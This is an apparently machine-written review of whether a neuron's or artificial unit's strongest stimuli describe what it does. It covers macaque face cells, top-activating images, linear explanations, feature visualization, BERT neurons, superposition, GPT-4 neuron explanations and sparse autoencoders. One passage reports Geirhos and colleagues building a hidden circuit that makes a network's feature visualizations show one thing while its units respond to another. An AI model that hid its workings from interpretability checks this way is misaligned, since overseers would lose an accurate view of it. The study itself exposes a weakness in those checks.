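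Shi and colleagues tested whether face cells handle faces differently from other objects. They recorded from the middle face patch and another further forward in three macaques. The main comparisons used the cells' responses to 1,525 human faces and 1,392 non-face objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds. The researchers used AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, to describe every image with 60 numbers, which placed faces and objects in the same space.

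They then fitted two axes to each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If the cell used a single axis for everything, as Vinken and colleagues' account implies, the two should have matched, but in 151 cells from the middle patch they did not. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the space that contains faces, while the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category.

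The mismatch was probably not an artefact of comparing two very different sets of images. When Shi and colleagues applied the same analysis to units in AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction, the face and object axes were correlated. The monkey results also stayed the same when the researchers mixed faces and objects instead of showing them in separate blocks.

Vinken and colleagues found that a cell's responses to objects can predict how strongly it prefers faces to objects. This is because the object axis points towards faces, but the responses to objects do not predict which faces the cell prefers.

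Shi and colleagues next fitted the axes separately in successive windows of 20 milliseconds. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's face axis resembled its object axis, so the cell fired more to images further in the direction of faces, whether or not the image was a face. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object axes stayed the same throughout. In 62 per cent of cells in the middle patch, the face axis clearly reversed in the two dimensions that best separated the images. These cells now tended to respond least to the faces that had driven them hardest.

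A hypothetical cell shows how this affects the idea of a preferred face. If $x$ is a face's position along the early axis, with the average face at 0, the cell fires at $60 + 10x$ spikes a second in the early window and $30 - 8x$ in the late one.

| Position of the face, $x$ | Early rate | Late rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 40 | 46 | 43 |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 14 | 47 |

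The face at 2 is the preferred stimulus in the early window and the least effective of the three in the later one. An experimenter who averaged the two windows would conclude that the cell hardly distinguished between the faces, although it distinguishes strongly between them in each window. Shi and colleagues think this kind of averaging probably explains why the face axes pointed in such varied directions in their first analysis.

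Besides reversing their early tuning, the cells became tuned to new combinations of features in their late responses. One cell's new tuning ran from faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin to faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin. Describing 90 per cent of the variation in the population's responses to faces took 79 dimensions early on and 91 later.

The change also made it easier to tell faces apart. Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from the recorded activity, then used a face-recognition network to check whether each reconstruction matched the right person. Early responses worked best with only a few cells because they reflected the largest differences between faces, while late responses did better with many cells because their more varied tuning captured finer differences. Performance still improved over time when the researchers used synthetic faces that varied only in these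 finer features.

How strongly the cells fired to an image did not determine whether the code changed. Animal bodies without visible faces evoked more firing than some faces did, but no change of axis. Some degraded faces evoked weak responses and still triggered the change. Arcaro and colleagues had shown that a body can make face cells fire, but strong firing to a body evidently does not mean that the cells process it as they would a face. A high firing rate and a switch to the late code are therefore different signs that a face is present, and a search for the preferred stimulus measures only the firing rate.

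The cells in the forward patch changed later than those in the middle patch, so feedback from the forward patch is unlikely to have caused the change in the middle patch. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections within the middle patch are responsible. In a model network, they showed that inhibition between neighbouring cells could reverse an axis.

These findings restore a special role for faces, because the face patches switched codes for faces and not for other objects. Monkey faces also triggered the switch reliably, dog faces less consistently, and illusory faces only weakly. It is less clear whether the mechanism is specific to faces, because many neurons outside the face patches also changed their tuning for their own preferred stimuli, though usually less strongly. Familiarity matters too. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier report that a cell's axis can change late in its response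 to a familiar face.

"Face cell" therefore reasonably describes what these neurons respond to early on, but it leaves out how they later distinguish one face from another. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning in which a cell always responds to a stimulus the same way. She points to similar changes in how the brain processes speech.

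We don't yet know how downstream neurons use the two codes. When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder on early responses and applied it to late ones, or the reverse, it failed completely to reconstruct the faces. A neuron that receives these spikes would have the same problem if it weighted them the same way throughout the response. Perhaps different neurons use the early and late spikes, or the same neurons combine them differently as the response develops. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the experiment could not show whether they used the late responses to recognise a face.

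## Do the strongest activations of units in vision networks describe what those units do?

Lehky and Sejnowski had only 27 hidden units to interpret. An image classifier such as GoogLeNet has about seven thousand, and researchers usually judge a unit by the images that activate it most. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows an AI model the 20 images, out of 50,000, that most activate a unit and asks it whether the unit responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations found by training a second network to rebuild those activations from a few active elements. People see each feature's top images and a synthesised picture, then describe the feature or click where they expect it in a new photograph.

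Top images can correctly identify what drives a unit. *LINE* (2026) tested labels for units in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by using an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a photograph. When a volcano or a steam train was removed, the activations of the units with those labels fell almost to zero. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so this test avoids the ambiguity in Nguyen and colleagues' example of a bird on a branch.

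A unit can be most active at one place in an image because of something elsewhere in it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a feature labelled "Despair" was most active at a patch of background floor. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that it came from spilled pills in another part of the picture.

These tests examine what drives a unit. Researchers can find out what the unit contributes by removing it and running the network again on the same images.

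### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images?

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activation of each unit in ResNet-50 to zero, one unit at a time, and tested the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each unit was a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image, and they averaged its activation over all positions.

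For each image $x$, they compared the network with and without unit $k$:

$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta\,\text{correct}}{\text{total correct}} - \frac{\Delta\,\text{loss}}{\text{total loss}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta\,\text{correct}$ is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. The loss is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability, and $\Delta\,\text{loss}$ is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it. The totals cover all the images. A positive impact $I_k(x)$ means the unit helps with that image.

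They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the unit, and calculated the share of its total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all images}} |I_k(x)|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the impact. The table compares the measured averages with this even share and with a simple model.

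| Images | Even share | First layer | Last group of layers | All units | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% | 85% |

The automatic labelling methods MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use the 15 and 100 images, respectively, that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng found that these images account, on average, for about 0.26 and 1.5 per cent of the unit's impact.

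The 100 images that activate a unit most strongly account for about 7.6 times as much of its effect as they would if all images contributed equally. This ratio is 1.6 in the first layer and about 10 in the last group of layers. Top images are therefore a better guide to a unit's effect in later layers, although even there they account for little of it.

The exponential model in the last column assumes that a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, like the spike counts of some V1 and IT neurons, and that the unit's impact on an image is proportional to its activation. The top fraction $\beta$ of images then accounts for a share $\beta(1 - \ln\beta)$ of the total impact. This prediction is close to the measured average except in the bottom half of the images, which have more impact than the model predicts. Strong activations could therefore have large effects and still account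 for little of the total impact because they are rare.

### Does the measure exaggerate weak activations?

Setting a unit to zero can make ordinary activations look more important than they are. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for the 1 per cent of images that contain its feature and 5 for all the others, and that its impact is proportional to how much the experimenter changes the activation. Setting it to zero attributes 1.2 per cent of the impact to the top 1 per cent of images, but setting it to its average, 5.01, attributes half the impact to them. Using the average measures the effect of the unit's variation, while using zero also includes the effect of removing a constant output that later layers were trained to receive. Oikarinen and Weng used averages in a later test, but not when they calculated shares of impact like these.

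Taking absolute values can also lower the top images' share of a unit's impact. For example, a unit might improve the network's results by 0.1 on each of its top 100 images and change them by 0.001 on each of the other 49,900, helping on half and hurting on half. The top images would then provide all of the unit's net benefit but only 17 per cent of its impact. The small effects do change the network's outputs, but they may be side effects rather than anything useful.

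These shares also come from a single network. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran a related test. They divided activations into five ranges, removed one range at a time, and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Removing the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and removing each of the others changed 11.6 to 13.8 per cent. The network therefore uses weak activations as well as strong ones.

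The same test also gives some support for focusing on the strongest activations. Removing only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, almost as many as removing the entire highest range, which is much wider. Counting changed predictions ignores the small shifts in loss that Oikarinen and Weng included, which may partly explain why the strongest activations look more important here.

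### Do weaker activations come from different images?

The top images can describe a unit correctly even if they account for a small share of its impact. Suppose a unit responds equally to every bird and to nothing else, and 5 per cent of 50,000 images contain birds. Its top 100 images account for 4 per cent of its impact, but the label "bird" also describes the other 2,400 images that activate it. A label based on the top images fails only if weaker activations come from a different kind of image.

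In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found units that respond to the same kind of image at high and low activations, and units that don't. They divided each unit's activation range into eight equal steps and counted the image categories in each step. Unit 140 responded mostly to birds throughout its range, though to different types at different strengths. Unit 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, which labelling methods that used only its top activations missed.

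La Rosa and colleagues looked for such differences more systematically, mainly in the last layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, which had been trained to recognise scenes. Their images came with outlines of the objects, parts and colours. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT sky", that best matched the places where the unit was active. They scored each match by dividing the area where the combination and the activation overlapped by the total area the two covered.

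In the trained network, 93 per cent of units had an uninformative label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", in the lowest activation range. In the second-lowest range 37 per cent did, and in the top three almost none did. Untrained networks produced such labels in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as the default for random activations.

Many units became gradually more specific as their activations rose from the range with default labels to the peak. Moderate activations matched general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones matched particular objects, often with the weaker activations surrounding the object in the same picture. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. The top images for such a unit show only a narrow version of what it responds to. Another unit's activation ranges matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, which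 have nothing obvious in common.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts in at least one of five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier found this in 31 per cent of units when they looked only at the highest activations. Some of the increase comes from checking more ranges. If each range independently had a 31 per cent chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84 per cent of units would have them in at least one. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

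Even the best labels fitted loosely. In the highest range, the average overlap score was 0.09, and the labelled concepts covered only 22 per cent of the area where the units were active. An incomplete list of concepts could explain some of the loose fit. But a mismatch between the labels of two ranges is weaker evidence when the labels don't describe their own ranges well.

### Can people predict a unit's ordinary responses?

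Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used people's judgements instead of labels, so their results do not depend on a list of concepts. They tested more than 1,900 online participants on 767 units from nine networks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

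When the two photographs also came from the extremes, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same examples but used photographs with less extreme activations. They drew these from the 99th percentile of activations, then the 95th and the 85th, with matching changes at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling. Units that people understood well at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to understand.

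This drop suggests that top images reveal little about a unit's ordinary responses, since an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of images do. But people may also have made more mistakes because the two photographs differed much less in activation than before. If activations follow an exponential distribution, the 99th percentile of 1.2 million images is only about a third of the maximum, and the smaller difference would cause more mistakes even among people who had roughly the right idea of the unit.

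Another possible explanation for the fall is that the extreme images formed a separate group with its own cause. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But images can differ in content even when the distribution is smooth, as they do for unit 136.

They also found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how easy the unit was to understand. This contrasts with the usual view of neurons, in which a preferred stimulus best describes cells that respond sparsely. A unit that responds rarely can still respond to several unrelated things, or to something people find hard to recognise.

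### Explaining the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, according to human labels or a model trained to match images with text. The weight $w_i$ is the concept's effect on the predicted activation. The description of unit 136 begins with weights of 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. A weighted sum can include a concept that only moderately activates the unit, which a single label for the unit's top images would leave out.

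To find the weights, they fitted the sum to activations across the whole range. They added a concept only if it raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02, and they used at most ten concepts. They then tested the description on new images, using a different model to judge which concepts were present.

In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, predictions from the linear descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. Labels from CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method tested, scored 0.19. The comparison was uneven because the linear descriptions averaged 4.7 concepts, while the earlier methods gave one. But length was not their only advantage, since in one vision transformer, a different kind of network, they averaged only 1.8 concepts and still scored 0.35 against 0.17.

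A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14 per cent of the variance. The two most extreme images explained the predicted responses of V4 neurons about as well, although the measurements differ. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. On a scale where using the unit's average activation scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, the linear descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier methods at most 0.02, so most of what these units contributed remained undescribed.

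The models that judged the concepts may have limited these scores, but Oikarinen and Weng think a large part of the difficulty is that many units have no simple explanation. A few transformer units do have one, with correlations above 0.9.

Later work has supported fitting labels to a unit's whole range of activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two networks. For each unit, crowd workers judged which of 90 images contained the concept named in the label. Linear explanations did best, which the paper attributes to their being the only ones fitted to all activations. It also finds that methods fitted to the strongest activations give labels that are too specific to describe weaker ones.

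A score based only on top images can also have the opposite fault of accepting labels that are too broad. If all of a unit's top images show dogs, the labels "animal" and "object" match them as well as "dog" does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), from the same laboratory as linear explanations, brought 19 evaluation methods into one framework and applied two sanity checks, one for missing labels and one for extra labels. Scores based only on strongly activating inputs failed, as did those based on a mixture of top and random images. The high scores that some labels received in earlier work may therefore be weak evidence that those labels were right.

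### Units that respond to something's absence

A unit's activation can also depend on what an image does not contain. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this by combining a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept with a positive input from something else. For example, an output for "Irish setter" can rise when the image contains a setter's features and fall when it contains the snout of another breed. The images that activate this output most will show setters, but they won't show that the other breed's snout lowers its activation.

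Hesse and colleagues tested this on a small network they built, so they already knew that rightward motion excited its output and leftward motion suppressed it. The inputs that produced the highest output showed only the rightward motion. When they searched for the inputs that produced the lowest output, they found the leftward motion. They recommend using both searches. Karantzas and colleagues similarly looked for the images that least excited real neurons.

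They also point out a gap in linear explanations. Many networks set negative values to zero before passing them on, and Oikarinen and Weng used the activations after this step. A suppressing concept then looks the same as one with no effect if both leave the unit at zero. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the lowest value before this step. Because slightly negative and very negative values both become zero, the strength of the suppression affects later layers only when the unit would otherwise have been active.

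### Are synthesised images a better guide?

Researchers synthesise images partly to avoid the ambiguity of photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict the responses of units in Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later extended the task to more networks.

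Ten participants chose the more activating photograph 82 per cent of the time when shown synthesised examples and 92 per cent of the time when shown photographs as examples. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the scores were 72 per cent with synthesised examples and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and units that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

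The comparison favours photographs in one way, because the participants had to judge photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. They also designed the task to make people as accurate as possible, using test images from the two extremes of activation, so 82 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the test images from the 99th percentile, people with synthesised examples did little better than guessing.

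With a single strongly activating example, accuracy was 73 per cent for photographs and about 64 per cent for synthesised images. Adding more examples improved accuracy, as did adding images from the low end of the unit's activation range. One picture of a unit's preferred stimulus is therefore a particularly weak basis for predicting its responses.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined activity inside Inception-V1. They synthesised images for its output units, whose correct labels are known. If a synthesised "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat.

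Researchers measured how similarly two images activated each layer, on a scale where photographs from different categories scored 0 and photographs from the same category scored 1. Synthesised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own category through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthesised image need not have the colours or textures of a photograph. But the mismatch continued into layers that other researchers describe as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects. The synthesised image activated the chosen output largely through a different path in the network than photographs do, so it was poor evidence of how the network processes photographs. This result comes from one network and one method of synthesis.

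Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this difference. They added a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthesised images with over 99 per cent accuracy, and used it to switch a unit between two behaviours, so that the unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised image showed a doughnut. Altering every output unit this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical synthesised images without changing the network's accuracy.

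They then proved a more general limit. Suppose we know which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no prediction method that uses only these extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

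This holds even for a linear unit with more than one input. Geirhos and colleagues limit each pixel separately, so the best image shows only the signs of the weights. The earlier result that a linear neuron's preferred stimulus determines its other responses applies when the image's total energy is fixed instead.

The proof covers the worst case, and trained units are not chosen to be as misleading as possible. People in Borowski's experiments predicted responses better than chance, but that success depends on regularities in how trained units behave, which researchers have to establish separately.

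Newer methods try to make synthesised images more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the statistics of the features these images produce inside the network to those of real images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints introduce the researcher's biases, and uses a generative model of natural images instead.

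In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 participants saw synthesised images for an output unit, then two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Their accuracy depended on both the network and the method of synthesis. Borowski's scores therefore apply to the 2017 method she and her colleagues tested, and a better method might do as well as photographs. It would still show only where a unit's activation is highest, so the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved would still apply.

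## Which parts of the neuroscience critique carry over to artificial units?

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network on any input, so the electrode's bias towards active cells has no direct counterpart. A smaller version of the problem remains, because nobody can describe a unit that never activates on the inputs they try. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a small language model. Of these features, 168 activated on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 on fewer than one in a million. The researchers excluded all 460 from further analysis, but they knew that this was 11 per cent of the total, whereas Olshausen had to estimate the share of V1 cells that electrodes miss.

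Researchers still choose which units to show. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the features they examine most closely because those were easier to analyse. Researchers also choose which dataset to search for top-activating examples, which can change what a unit appears to do.

### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and searched four collections, totaling 624,712 sentences, for the sentences that activated it most.

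In a collection of Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

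Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets and only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found patterns in the top examples for 82 per cent of these directions. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent something.

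Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together in its embedding space, where each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction in such a region are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents.

Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. For 1.6 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, the frequency changed in the same direction in all four collections. Based on the rates within each collection, only about 0.06 per cent would be expected to do so if the collections were unrelated. This test used the whole range of activations, and someone reading only the top ten sentences could easily have missed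 these relationships.

A more varied dataset should help, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its top examples on the grounds that they came from a large mixed collection. But mixing collections can hide a pattern. For most pairs of the BERT collections, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations did not overlap, so merging the two would have produced a top ten drawn entirely from one of them.

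The BERT result may not apply equally to all units, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the model's final output. There is less reason to expect individual meanings in these coordinates than in the hidden units inside a layer.

### Interference instead of noise

Butts and Goldman found that a single noisy neuron best encodes its preferred stimulus because intermediate firing rates are ambiguous. This argument for focusing on the stimulus that drives a unit hardest usually doesn't carry over to artificial units. An artificial unit without noise has the same activation every time it receives the same input, so even a small difference in activation can distinguish two inputs.

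However, a unit's activation can still be ambiguous if unrelated inputs produce the same value. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose each feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, with length 1. The network's activations are then $x = \sum_j f_j d_j$, and measuring them along feature $i$'s direction gives

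$$d_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The second term is interference from other features. If the directions are random and there are $n$ units, each $d_i \cdot d_j$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $k$ other features active at strength 1, the interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

With 512 units and 20 other active features, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Suppose that it is normally distributed and that the feature of interest is present at strength 1 in one input in a thousand. The feature is then present in only 15 per cent of inputs with a measurement above 0.5, but in 97 per cent of those with a measurement above 0.8. Interference can therefore make strong activations the most reliable sign of a feature, as Barlow supposed for neurons.

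Repeating an input averages out noise but not interference. To average out interference, the experimenter has to vary the rest of the input while keeping the feature constant. A later layer with access to the features that cause the interference can also partly correct for it.

Researchers disagree about how much interference real networks contain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. She does not expect it in the layers' hidden neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

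A unit can also respond to unrelated things because doing so improves the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The model receives four equally common kinds of input and has to predict the token (a word or piece of a word) that follows, which is different for each kind. If the neuron detects only one kind, the model's average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two kinds, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour a neuron that responds to two kinds, and it would be wrong to treat either kind as its real meaning and the other as interference.

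### Does a network need selective units?

Removing a unit shows what it contributes to a finished network, but not whether the network had to develop such a unit. Another unit may also do the same job and hide the effect of the removal. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead trained image classifiers to have more or less selective units. They measured a unit's selectivity for image classes with

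$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the unit's favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for all the others. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average selectivity from the loss that training minimises, so a negative $\alpha$ discouraged selective units and a positive one encouraged them.

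A ResNet18 trained normally on a set of small photographs had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57 per cent of test images correctly. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that drives it most as to the others, and one with a selectivity of 0.22 about 1.6 times as strongly. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than in the normal network, but it declined when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

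In a smaller network trained on another dataset, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss in accuracy of about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity always reduced accuracy. In the ResNet18, even the smallest increase they tried reduced accuracy significantly, and the largest lowered it to about 25 per cent.

The network might have moved its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To check, the researchers searched for the most selective mixtures and found that their selectivity fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed much the same. Information about classes therefore remained available near the output, even though individual units had become less selective.

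These results show that a strong preference for one class is a poor measure of a unit's usefulness, but not that preferred stimuli are uninformative. A unit that detects wheels equally well on cars, buses and bicycles has low class selectivity, yet its preferred stimulus could accurately show what it detects. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers.

Units in a language model can be made easier to describe without making the model worse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Descriptions of its neurons were tested on how well they identified the text that activates each neuron. They scored 0.866, where guessing scores 0.5, which was 43 per cent higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same loss. One neuron responded to verbs about planning and another to references to loud sounds. This finding does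 not conflict with the result on class selectivity, because the test measures how well people or models can describe what activates a neuron.

### Explanations written by a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the interpretation of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked for a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

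They produced explanations for about 300,000 neurons, and about 1,700 of those explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations in two ways.

The researchers first asked GPT-3.5 for words and phrases that fitted each explanation, put them in sentences, and checked whether they activated the neuron. Only 64 per cent of these did. The researchers then searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and found that 50 per cent fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to one sentence about Thursday but responded to one about Philadelphia. Across the 300 neurons, the explanations' original scores barely correlated with their performance on this test (−0.1).

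This could happen because the original scoring method used only ten passages for each neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years.

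Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the activations the explanations missed may have been much weaker than those GPT-4 had seen. If so, the 50 per cent figure understates how well the explanations describe a neuron's strongest activations, but not how well they describe the neuron as a whole.

The second test examined causal effects. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation during "The year after 2023 is" with its activation during "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers made such replacements in groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random, though explanations about numbers did better than chance.

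Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent by this measure produced 80 per cent of the causal effect. This method had an advantage, because it used the activations on the test inputs. But the result shows that some neurons carried the relevant information and that the explanations had failed to identify them. Changing a single neuron was not enough to change the answer in any of the tasks tested, so part of the difficulty may lie in describing neurons one at a time.

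More recent explanations can score well and still miss much of what a neuron responds to. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that has an interpretability score of 0.93 but responds to everyday prose as well as mathematical notation.

### Sparse autoencoder features at low and high activations

Sparse autoencoders should help if neurons are hard to describe because each one takes part in many features. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98 per cent for activations above 5, but only 25 per cent when the feature is barely active.

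Only about 25 per cent of the weakest activations come from Arabic script, but that is about 190 times the script's usual frequency, so even a weak activation is evidence of Arabic script. The other three quarters come from something else, which the top examples would not show. Interference could produce this pattern. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a feature's direction may be slightly wrong, which would matter most at low activations.

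The weak activations may have little effect on this model. Because the model has only one layer, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of this feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. Removing the feature worsened predictions of Arabic tokens both near its maximum activation and at about half that level. The argument is weaker for larger models, where later layers can change the size of the effect.

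The label "Arabic script" is also too broad. The feature does not respond to the common prefix "al-", which has a separate feature in the autoencoder. Overall, the feature's activation correlates at 0.74 with a measure of whether the text is Arabic, which corresponds to 55 per cent of the variance.

To assess more typical features, the researchers divided the activation range of each feature and neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. An annotator who did not know which intervals came from features or neurons scored 412 of them on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Explanations fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so using features reduced the problem but did not remove it.

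Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. The reconstruction used the features' actual activations, so this figure does not measure how much of the layer the descriptions explain. A fairer test would use activations predicted from the descriptions, as Oikarinen and Weng did for units in image classifiers.

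Features with similar top examples can also have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that respond to green-related text and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for colour codes, and when it was suppressed, the model answered a request for the code for green with the code for blue. The features' preferred inputs did not reveal this difference, but their outgoing connections did, as in Lehky and Sejnowski's network.

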